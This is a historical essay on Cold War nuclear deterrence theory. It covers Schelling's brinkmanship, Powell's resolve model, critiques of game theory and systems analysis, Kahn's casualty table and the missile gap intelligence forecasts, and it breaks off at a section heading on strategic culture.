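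Field argues that once its cities are in ruins, a country gains nothing by killing millions of people on the other side, so a rational victim would not retaliate and a rational attacker would have nothing to fear. Field concludes that deterrence worked because leaders were human and did not behave like the selfish, perfectly rational players of game theory. This is persuasive about the victim but less so about the attacker, who, under the first set of payoffs, would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the victim would not retaliate for an attack to be worthwhile.

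### Schelling's change of direction

To explain deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling began by giving up the zero-sum game. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), he argued that purely opposed interests are a special case, found in wars of extermination and hardly anywhere else. Most conflicts resemble labour disputes. A strike that bankrupts the employer is no success for the workers, and the most successful strike may be one that never takes place. On this view, deterrence is bargaining between enemies who both want to avoid the worst outcome.

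One result about commitment was that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his own choices, provided the other side sees him do it. A small garrison cannot stop an invasion, but the garrison's destruction would make it very hard for its government to stay out of the war, and an invader who understands this may not attack. Schelling called such a force a trip wire. He added that a threat also needs an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies, because an enemy who expects to be destroyed whatever he does has no reason to comply.

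Schelling also studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither a place nor a time. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. The payoffs are the same wherever the two people meet, so a mathematician who knew only the payoffs could not predict the choice of Grand Central. Schelling later suggested that the convention against using nuclear weapons was also a focal point. Field disagrees, because a focal point helps people choose among several equilibria, and in his view the nuclear confrontation had only one.

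In 1958 Schelling described the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Two countries with vulnerable bombers are in a similar position, and a false alarm could start a war that neither wants.

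That danger could also serve as a threat. A leader cannot easily convince anyone that he would deliberately start a war that would destroy his own country, but he can more credibly threaten to start or prolong a crisis in which such a war might begin by accident or through loss of control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and the tactic is commonly called brinkmanship.

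Schelling wrote that the study of mixed-motive games was partly empirical. He thought that even the principles of good play could not be worked out by deduction alone, and he called for more experiments. In September 1961 he ran war games at Camp David for officials and strategists, including Kaysen, Enthoven and Henry Kissinger. According to Field, he could not get either team to use nuclear weapons, however hard he provoked them.

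### A brinkmanship calculation

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned Schelling's idea into a formula. Let *w* be the value to a country of winning the dispute, *s* the cost of backing down and *d* the cost of a nuclear disaster. If the country accepts a risk *r* of disaster in order to win, its expected payoff is *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. If it backs down, its payoff is −*s*. It should hold on as long as the first is at least as large as the second, so the greatest risk it will accept is

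*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

Powell calls *R* the country's resolve. Some invented values show how it behaves.

| Value of winning (*w*) | Cost of backing down (*s*) | Cost of disaster (*d*) | Greatest acceptable risk (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18% |
| 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 10% |

Suppose that the first row describes one country and the third row its opponent. If both know this, the first country gives way at once, because its opponent will always accept more risk. If the first country's loss from disaster is really 100, as in the second row, its resolve is 18 per cent and the opponent gives way. Who wins therefore depends on whether losing several cities is a hundred times as bad as losing a dispute over Berlin or ten times as bad, which no one can observe. Nor can anyone observe whether the leaders in charge that week would see it in such terms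 at all.

Real crises are harder still, because neither side knows the other's resolve. Powell compares them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides have run the level of risk at which the lower bidder gave up. In one of his illustrations, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A country whose resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, since holding out longer adds danger without guaranteeing victory. He calls the numbers behind such examples merely suggestive.

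The results also change with the structure of the model. In the 2003 version, more resolve always makes a country hold out longer. In Powell's earlier model, from *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, the two sides move in turn. There, greater resolve can make a country less likely to win, and reducing misperception can make a crisis more dangerous. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) pointed out that military strength plays almost no part in the standard accounts, largely because their designers assumed it away. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that emotion brings chance into a crisis in ways that cost-benefit calculations miss.

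Powell defends such models by arguing that some of their conclusions hold for a wide range of payoffs, for example that a crisis is unlikely when both sides know which of them cares more, and that uncertainty about this makes a crisis more dangerous. As some historical support for the mechanism, Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 believed war could come without anyone deciding on it, accepted some risk of it and used that risk to put pressure on Moscow. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the crisis as a game of chicken that both sides play over time. But a contributor to a roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum on international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and that Trachtenberg warned strategists against relying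 on lofty abstractions.

### How much the theory shaped policy

RAND worked extensively on game theory in its early years, but little of the mathematics reached the people who made nuclear policy. Hitch (1960), in *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, still counted uncertainties with "game" elements among the most intractable problems in the field. Dalkey (1964), in *Solvable Nuclear War Models*, solved a game of nuclear war exactly, but only in a very simple version with one weapon. He also had to assume a rule for how leaders' concern grows as damage approaches a critical level.

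Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at RAND and one of the first writers on nuclear strategy, found little use for the refinements of game theory, but he valued its constant reminder that an opponent will react, which he thought earlier war planners had often forgotten. Schelling came to a similar view, writing in his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* that he had hoped, "I now think mistakenly", to redirect game theory towards practical problems. Most game theorists had stayed with the mathematics. An editor had also made him delete some two-by-two tables from an article on arms control for fear that they would intimidate readers.

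In the same preface, Schelling describes the response to the book that had pleased him most. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him that it had transformed his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his subtler arguments had done this, but learned that Strachey had never before understood that a conflict could be non-zero-sum. If such a basic idea was new to someone with Strachey's experience, game theory could be useful to officials who would never solve a game.

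Historians mostly agree that the game theory applied to nuclear strategy had little formal content. Paul Erickson thinks that Schelling, in trying to reorient game theory, stripped it of nearly everything that made it a theory. Field holds that game theory was good at justifying policies that no one pursued and at explaining a war that did not happen. He also finds little sign of Schelling's influence in the nuclear debates of the 1950s. The Air Force, for instance, came to favor attacking Soviet weapons instead of cities after the Navy's new missile submarines threatened its budget. The submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to attack anything except cities, so the new strategy kept a role for bombers and land-based missiles.

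Schelling's informal ideas had more influence, with mixed results. His friend John McNaughton, who joined the Pentagon on his recommendation, helped persuade it not to block the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1964 McNaughton had to plan a campaign of gradually increasing pressure on North Vietnam, and Field says he based it on Schelling's ideas about limited war. He asked Schelling what the United States wanted North Vietnam to do, how bombing would achieve that, how Washington would know it had worked, and what would stop the North from starting again. They could not answer any of these questions. Schelling advised limiting the bombing to three weeks, but it began in 1965 and lasted more than three years. Field judges that, if anything, it strengthened the North's will to fight.

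### Strategic stability

Schelling's most influential idea for arms control was stability. A nuclear balance is stable when neither side has much to gain by striking first, even in a crisis. A country may therefore be safer if its enemy's retaliatory weapons are well protected, because an enemy who does not fear being disarmed has less reason to strike first. Few people would have reached that conclusion by treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game. The idea gave American and Soviet negotiators a purpose other than reducing the number of weapons, and supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences used it to argue that defending cities could make war more likely.

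The historian Benjamin Wilson has shown that the idea did not come from game theory. Schelling's 1958 paper on surprise attack starts with a game but switches halfway through to a model in which each side keeps adjusting its likelihood of attacking in response to the other's. Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s and had used the same technique to study how national income settles at a steady level.

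A simplified version with invented numbers shows the resemblance. Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking through accident or false alarm, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Each side's fear raises the other's, but by less each time, and both chances settle at 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until one side attacks. Keynesian economists use the same formula to calculate how far an extra dollar of spending raises national income when people spend a fixed share of what they receive. Protecting the retaliatory forces makes each side respond less to the other's fear, so both chances settle at a lower level.

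In game theory, "stable" means almost the opposite of what Schelling meant by it. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable because neither player can gain by changing his choice alone, and in von Neumann's version mutual defection means nuclear war. Schelling's colleagues at RAND adopted the word quickly, partly because it supported the protected bombers and missiles they already favoured. They were less interested in his conclusion from his model that both sides might be safer without any warning systems, because there would be no false alarms, whereas Wohlstetter's plans for protecting the bombers depended on better warning.

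## Was deterrence theory rigorous? The critics and the replies

Around 1960 several strategists began writing for the general public, and some claimed the authority of science. Morgenstern wrote that game theory had produced rules "directly applicable to military problems". Wohlstetter described systems analysis as applying "the method of science" to political and military choices. The political scientist Philip Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), quoted both remarks and argued that no such science existed. Other critics had worked with the methods themselves. Blackett and Solly Zuckerman had done operations research in the Second World War, and Anatol Rapoport was a game theorist.

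### Calculation without combat reports

When Blackett's group changed the setting of a depth charge, the crews' next reports gave some idea of whether the change had worked. In *Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking* (1961), he attacked American writers for applying mathematics to nuclear war, for which no such reports existed. Zuckerman later summed up Blackett's warning in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in 1985, writing that when a model of war is abstract, its assumptions determine its answers.

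Nobody could learn about nuclear war from actual operations, the way Zuckerman had learned about wartime bombing. He was a zoologist who had come to bombing from medicine and the study of apes, and he wrote that his commanders had the sense not to ask his opinion until he had learned what happened in operations.

Wohlstetter answered some of Blackett's points in "Sin and Games in America" (1964) and returned to the dispute in the 1985 letters. He wrote that his air-base team had worked for three years before issuing its final report, and that game theory "played no role at all". The team included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer who had built overseas bases and a former combat bombardier. Air Staff officers spent months reviewing the draft. SAC adopted the main recommendation in October 1953 and held exercises in 1954 and 1955 to test it. Blackett could not have known the details,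 because the study was top secret and closed to foreigners when he wrote. Zuckerman admitted that he had never heard of the study until he read the book he was reviewing.

This is a good defence of the air-base study but a weaker one of the theory that grew out of it. An exercise could show how long a B-47 took to refuel at a forward base, but not how much damage Soviet leaders would risk or whether they were thinking of attacking at all. Wohlstetter needed to know such things to argue, as he did in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", that deterrence was hard to maintain. In the version that The Black Vault reproduces, he insisted on treating both sides' strategies quantitatively while calling the available information, both secret and public, "precarious".

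Blackett also accused the strategists of choosing their assumptions to suit themselves. They held that the West must plan against what the Soviet Union could do, yet they expected Soviet planners to trust the West's peaceful intentions. A Soviet general who applied the same rule to SAC's bombers would have concluded that his country was in great danger.

The charge does not fit every strategist. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote that the Soviet Union was most likely to strike if it thought the United States was about to, and that American forces should therefore avoid looking "trigger-happy". John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010) reprints this passage and others in which Kahn urged readers not to make the enemy feel more insecure than necessary.

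### Rapoport on utilities and probabilities

Game theorists use "utilities" to mean the numbers that measure what each side values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to find them by asking people to choose between gambles. In an example adapted from *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae, 2018), a traveller likes London best, with a utility of 1, and Cairo least, with a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Singapore and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo, Singapore has a utility of 0.2.

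Rapoport, in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), objected that strategists had no sound basis for the utilities or the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes of a nuclear war. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war.

A small error in the estimated chance of war can change which policy looks better. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy A carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill 50 million of its citizens, and policy B carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill 120 million. The expected number of deaths is 1 million under A and 1.2 million under B, so A looks better. If the chance of war under A is really 3 per cent, expected deaths under A rise to 1.5 million and B looks better, but no one has observations that could distinguish 2 per cent from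 3.

The calculation also contains a moral choice, because it gives no weight to deaths abroad. Suppose that the war would also kill 150 million foreigners under A and 50 million under B. If the government counts everyone and keeps the original probabilities, the expected deaths are 4 million under A and 1.7 million under B. It should now prefer B, although nobody has changed an estimate. Rapoport feared that analysts would make such choices without noticing them, or without telling anyone.

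Kahn answered a similar complaint from the reviewer William Lee Miller, who had called his work amoral. In an October 1961 letter headed *On Thermonuclear War*, he wrote that he had not used formal game theory in his book of that name. He suspected that people who attacked game theory were objecting to too much rationality. He agreed that a technical approach was not enough on moral questions. But he compared his book to a treatise on cancer surgery, whose author does not need to keep repeating that pain and death are bad, and he added that awe was the worst frame of mind for research.

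The comparison works only if the author and his readers agree on the purpose, as surgeons usually do. Strategists disagreed about how many foreign lives an American objective was worth but seldom discussed the question. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's analysts rarely talked about ethics, though moral judgments did surface in its political war games in the mid-1950s.

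Amadae goes further than Rapoport and argues that game theory itself favours preparing to fight and win a nuclear war over holding weapons in reserve. She names Kahn as the strategist whose war-fighting position prevailed by 1980. But if Kahn reached that position without formal game theory, as he told Miller, the mathematics can hardly have led him to it.

### Kahn's table of the dead

Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. It outraged many readers. One critic, quoted a few years later in The New York Review of Books, asked whether Kahn really existed. The book's best-known table pairs American deaths in a nuclear war with the time the economy would need to recover.

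| Dead | Years of economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable. He wanted to show that a war with 80 million dead would be far worse than one with 40 million, and that peacetime preparations could determine which occurred. He had already argued in *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) that a nuclear war would be a "limited catastrophe".

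Each death toll in the table describes a different hypothetical war and is not a forecast. The toll in a real war would depend on the size of the attack, its targets, the warning time and the shelters available. The toll in the last row is about nine-tenths of the 1960 population. Green complained that Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 to 90 million across his writings.

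The table's substantive claims are its recovery times. In every row they come to between 0.4 and 0.63 years per million dead, which looks more like a rule of thumb than the result of seven economic calculations. A real economy's recovery would also depend on other things, such as whether the refineries and railways survived.

The recovery times were based on a study that Kahn had led, RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), which covered shelters, fallout and economic recovery. Kahn divided the country into its largest cities and everything else, and argued that the rest could survive without the cities and eventually rebuild them. Green objected that this treated the parts of an industrial economy as if they did not depend on one another.

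Kahn also cited the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. The country had lost a third of its wealth, and the Germans had occupied an area with 40 per cent of its people and industry, yet by his account it rebuilt in six years. This is useful evidence that a country can recover from enormous losses, but the Soviet government had months to move factories and workers east, and the land it retook was not contaminated by fallout.

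The most damaging criticism came from Kahn himself. In a passage Green quotes, Kahn is confident that the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties if each came alone, but he admits that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study", and that if everything happened together "one cannot help but have some doubts". In a nuclear war everything would happen together. For example, farmers might have to stay in shelters at planting time while the factories that made their fuel were in ruins. So the study left the table's main assumption untested.

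Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the same question in 1979 and partly agreed with Kahn. In the chapter that Atomic Archive reproduces, its analysts thought that some people would quite probably survive, and that even a few million could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances. But they declined to estimate how many years recovery would take. They wrote that its speed, and whether it would happen at all, seemed to be "beyond calculation", partly because no one could tell whether the survivors would manage to organise themselves.

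In the book's preface, Kahn had defended his use of numbers by arguing that people could communicate even intuitive ideas accurately only by giving quantities. He tried to prevent false certainty with words such as "could" and "about". This is a fair defence of the order of the rows, since more destruction would almost certainly mean a slower recovery, but it hardly justifies the figures of 10, 20 and 50 years. Kahn could have given a range for each, and without ranges the table is a clear case of spurious precision.

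### Political assumptions in technical arguments

Kahn's policy depended on the recovery times. He thought the United States could not protect Western Europe by threatening a war that would destroy America, since nobody would believe the threat. In a 1960 extract from his work, he argued that the country needed "a capability for fighting and surviving wars", partly so that it could credibly threaten to start one. A president might conceivably carry out such a threat if recovery took ten years, but the threat would be empty and the policy would fail if the country would never recover.

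Green expanded his essay into a book, *Deadly Logic* (1966), which examined Kahn, Wohlstetter and Schelling. He accused them of presenting political choices as if experts had derived them. In the essay he remarked that Kahn's account of nuclear war suggested an obvious alternative, a desperate search for ways to disarm, which Kahn had treated only with contempt. This is unfair, because Kahn did give a reason. He thought that a country could easily hide hundreds of bombs under a disarmament agreement and would have an enormous advantage if the agreement broke down. But someone who accepts this reason must still decide whether hidden bombs are more dangerous than an unlimited arms race, which is partly a political judgment.

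Green found a similar gap in Schelling's work. In one of Schelling's experiments, two people separately decided how to split $100 between them and received the money only if their decisions matched. Most chose an equal split. Schelling thought the superpowers might settle on tacit limits in the same way, such as the convention against using nuclear weapons.

Green replied that the players came from the same culture, had little or nothing at stake and felt no hostility. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch ran comparable experiments with something closer to real hostility, he drew much gloomier conclusions. Green asked why anyone should believe one set of experiments and not the other. Schelling's case is stronger than Green's criticism suggests, because Schelling had called for more experiments and presented his parallels as possibilities, but those parallels were still a weak basis for advice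 about the Soviet Union.

Green also thought the theory relied on unrealistic assumptions about governments. For deterrence to work as the strategists described, most leaders of every nuclear power would need accurate information and would have to pursue its particular aims rationally nearly all the time. Yet even within the American government, officials fought over what the national interest was. He added that some of the more mathematical writers had proved only that a country would choose deterrence if it valued nothing except what deterrence protects.

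Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, partly defended the strategists. He was sceptical of their model of human behaviour, joking in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) that the rational decision-maker of strategic theory resembled an unusually subtle university professor. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968), he agreed that some strategists had claimed too much for their techniques, but he denied that they were less moral than other people. In his view, someone had to work out what followed from the existence of nuclear weapons, and the civilian strategists had given policy some direction when it might otherwise have drifted. Bull thus conceded most of what Green said about science, and his defence rests on the claim that strategy is worth studying even if it is closer to history or politics than to physics.

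### The assumptions of people who do not calculate

Kahn's more general answer to his critics was that people were right to be suspicious of calculations, but that arguments without numbers were no less misleading. An official who rejects the arithmetic still has to choose a policy, and the choice implies beliefs about the same unknowns. In the invented example above, an official who picks policy A to minimise deaths among the country's own citizens is acting as though the chance of war under A were below 2.4 per cent, since 2.4 per cent of 50 million is 1.2 million. If the official never works out that percentage, colleagues cannot question it.

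Critics of the strategists made such assumptions too. Many believed that the United States habitually overestimated future Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) disputed this in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, and the claim could at least be checked against old forecasts. Green's alternative to systems analysis was harder to check. He wrote that "only the prophetic literary imagination can discover the historical future", but gave no way to tell good prophets from bad ones.

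So the choice is between stated and unstated assumptions, and stated ones are better if readers can find and change them. The air-base team met this standard fairly well when it repeated its comparison assuming four times as many Soviet bombs. Kahn's table did not, because a reader who doubted his view of the economy could not work out how much the recovery times would change. Green also objected that a calculated conclusion seems more substantial than one offered as an opinion, even if the assumptions behind the calculation are only opinions.

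### Evidence from a war that did not happen

By the end of the Cold War, the strategists' defenders could point to more than forty years without a nuclear war. A comment in Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) reads, "But the balance of terror finally did work." It may have, but the same peace would also have followed if Soviet leaders had never wanted to attack, or if deterrence was unreliable and the world was lucky.

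The peace is weak evidence that deterrence worked, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose the chance of war was 0.1 per cent a year if deterrence worked well, the same if neither side ever meant to attack, and 2 per cent a year if deterrence was unreliable. The chance of forty years without war is then 0.999<sup>40</sup>, or 96 per cent, in each of the first two cases and 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or 45 per cent, in the third. Someone who began by thinking all three equally likely should end up giving 41 per cent to each of the first two and 19 per cent to the third, in which the world was lucky. Forty years of peace therefore cannot distinguish successful deterrence from a lack of any intention to attack, and it only roughly halves the odds that the world was lucky.

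Forty years of peace do count heavily against extreme pessimism. If the chance of war had been 20 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding it for that long would have been about 1 in 7,500. Von Neumann's certainty that war was coming therefore looks badly mistaken.

Political scientists tried to get better evidence from conventional crises. In *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979), Robert Jervis observed that the early theorists had done little to test their ideas against history. He also saw a problem with the case studies that followed. They concentrated on crises in which deterrence had failed, but when a government is deterred from attacking, there may be no crisis to study.

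For a broader test, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state had tried to deter an attack on another, and counted 31 successes, or 57 per cent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and concluded that most did not belong in the set, often because they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack. Huth and Russett defended their coding. Experts could not agree on which crises were tests of deterrence even though the archives for many of them were open, so a count of successes in the nuclear standoff would have been even less reliable.

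Frank Zagare defends game theory against the charge that it predicted a war that never happened. In *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2018), he disputes Field's claim that von Neumann saw the superpowers as players in a prisoner's dilemma. He cites William Poundstone, who thought it unlikely that anyone around 1950 saw the conflict that way. He also argues that a bad application does not discredit the method, just as a collapsed bridge does not discredit engineering.

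His own explanation keeps the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma but gives the victim of an attack a chance to retaliate. Each side ranks making an unanswered attack first, then peace, then war, then defeat. The victim will retaliate because it prefers war to defeat. An attacker who expects retaliation is choosing between war and peace, and doesn't attack because it prefers peace.

Rational players can therefore keep the peace, but only if the victim would rather fight than accept defeat. Field assumes that a purely self-interested victim would accept defeat, so the attacker should strike. The two scholars' models lead to opposite predictions because they differ on this one preference, which leaders would reveal only after a nuclear attack on their country.

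## Modelling the opponent: the missile gap, mirror imaging and Soviet strategic culture

American analysts in the 1950s could not observe what Soviet leaders wanted, and for several years they could not count Soviet missiles either. They relied on a model of the Soviet Union built from a few facts and many assumptions. In 1961, intelligence from satellites and a spy allowed them to check the model's missile estimates.

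### What a Soviet planner could do

Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argued against the common belief that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. He complained that Western writers imagined the Soviet Union attacking in whatever way suited the West, for example by sending its bombers over the Arctic and through the American radar line. He called these imagined attacks "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". A competent Soviet planner would instead look for the weakest point in the American forces.

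To retaliate, a force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Failure at any one of these steps would prevent retaliation. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack would be about one in a million, even in a very strong shelter. With a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, the odds would be that low even if each missile had only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it.

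Wohlstetter also explained why a Soviet government might want to attack. Like Kahn, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from the Second World War after losing more than 20 million people. If Soviet leaders expected to lose far fewer by striking first, and the alternative was defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, a surprise attack might be "the smaller risk". Leaders would not have to be reckless to reason this way, but they would have to choose the kind of losses their country had once endured because it was invaded, and Wohlstetter offered no evidence that they would.

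Wohlstetter also imagined a very well-informed planner. He argued that uncertainty troubles an attacker less because he can study the defender's weaknesses and choose when to strike. But a Soviet planner would have had to trust hundreds of rockets to work together in a launch that nobody had ever rehearsed. Wohlstetter knew how unreliable claims about new weapons were. By his account, the estimated cost of one American missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

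As in the air-base study, Wohlstetter recommended protecting the retaliatory force, and he warned against simply matching Soviet weapons. Others used his work selectively. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited him in support of deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal".

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States had already had a similar scare over bombers. In July 1955 the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few heavy bombers past Western observers more than once, and American analysts soon forecast that it would have several hundred within a few years. By early 1960 they had cut their forecast for the middle of that year to 135.

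By then the worry was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In December the American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The agencies had "arbitrarily defined" these thresholds, and the dates for 100 and 500 reflected what Soviet industry could probably achieve.

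The later forecasts are for numbers of launchers. The table lists estimates for mid-1961 made as that date approached. The August 1960 figures come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figures from CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The main figure in the last row is for September rather than mid-1961.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
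|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | no separate figure | about 50 |

The actual number was four, according to Parkinson and Potter's CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap*. Forecasts for later years were also far too high. In February 1960 the Air Force expected 640 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and the other agencies expected 350 to 450, but the Soviet Union had 91.

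The Army and Navy came closest to the actual size of the Soviet missile force, though this may not mean their methods were better. As Parkinson and Potter point out, the dissents in these estimates suited each service's short-term interests. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more Air Force bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy were competing for the same money.

### How the analysts arrived at hundreds

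Nobody had seen an operational launch site outside the Soviet test range, so the analysts reasoned from what they thought a Soviet planner would need. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the forecast of February 1960, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably do severe damage to the Strategic Air Command's bases and to unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could produce so many, and they saw no sign of one. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts had noted only 15 Soviet tests since the previous November, though it had expected 20 to 30. The analysts therefore forecast a smaller force, large enough to deter and to strike first if war seemed imminent.

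In the foreword, the estimators warned that their calculations were "especially sensitive" to differences between their own assumptions and those of Soviet planners. They repeated the exercise in August 1960 for *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, but the results varied so much with the inputs that they stopped using them to estimate Soviet goals. They relied instead on Soviet strategic ideas, production practices and their "sense of the tempo" of the programme. From these they drew up three illustrative programmes, each reflecting a different opinion about Soviet intentions, which would yield 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963.

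The best evidence against a large Soviet missile force was that analysts had found so little sign of one. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and there was no trace of such an effort. The Army's intelligence chief protested that his colleagues were rejecting this negative evidence and overestimating as a result. The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked in the right places.

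Both had a point, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Suppose the photographs covered a fifth of the likely areas, and that launch complexes were scattered at random and easy to recognise. Ten complexes would all escape notice about 11 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>), but two would escape 64 per cent of the time. The empty photographs were therefore strong evidence against a large force but weak evidence against a small one.

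### The evidence of 1961

A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 and ended the flights, but in August a Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs from orbit. A mission that December covered an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was exaggerating a programme that hardly existed. Inlow reacted to Penkovsky's first report by noting that, after three years of urgent collection, the evidence for Soviet deployment "really hadn't been much". Better photographs from June onwards showed sites under construction for a newer missile.

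The analysts had expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6, the missile it kept testing. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it needed enormous support facilities and a very cold liquid fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. In a September 1961 memorandum for President Kennedy, which General Cabell sent to General Taylor, the CIA explained that it had assumed a fairly steady programme but now believed Soviet leaders had deliberately built only a few SS-6s while they developed a better missile.

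Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst in 1961, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that a new intelligence estimate that year put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, against about forty on the American side. But the estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, even though the agencies had satellite photographs. It explained that the low end allowed for a token salvo from "a few launchers" at the test range and one other complex. Ellsberg's number is correct for the deployed force, and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) later confirmed that the SS-6 had been deployed on four launchers at one complex.

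Four launchers could not have carried out the attack that Wohlstetter feared. At the 40 to 65 per cent reliability that the Army cited in June 1961, about two missiles would have reached the United States, which had dozens of bomber bases. His advice to protect the bombers holds up better than his warning, because a protected force is useful however many missiles the enemy has. Building more missiles to close a gap makes sense only if the gap exists.

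### Mirror imaging and worst-case assumptions

People often blame such failures on mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons and values things as the analyst does. Worst-case assumptions are a different error, in which the analyst expects the opponent to do the most dangerous thing it can, regardless of what it thinks or wants.

The missile gap owed more to worst-case assumptions than to mirror imaging. In 1957 forecasters described what the Soviet Union could build, and politicians treated the result as a prediction. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new Secretary of Defense, announced that the intelligence agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviet Union intended to do, and that there was no missile gap. Senators led by Lyndon Johnson then asked Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, why "the yardstick" had changed. The Air Force, whose forecasts were the least accurate, did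 not assume that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Its intelligence chief thought they would never be content with deterrence and were seeking "decisive military superiority".

Mirror imaging contributed in a less obvious way. American planners thought mainly about attacks across the Arctic and expected their Soviet counterparts to do the same. But the Soviet Union put much of its effort into medium-range missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States. By October 1963 the agencies had identified about 675 launch positions for these missiles and admitted that they still had "difficulty in understanding the Soviet rationale". Mirror imaging could also be useful, as it led Inlow towards the truth when he assumed that building a missile base takes about as much labour in Russia as in America.

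Estimates of Soviet intentions could also be wrong. In 1963 US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but it had more than 1,000 by then. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes such underestimates to analysts failing to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments.

### From Leites to strategic culture

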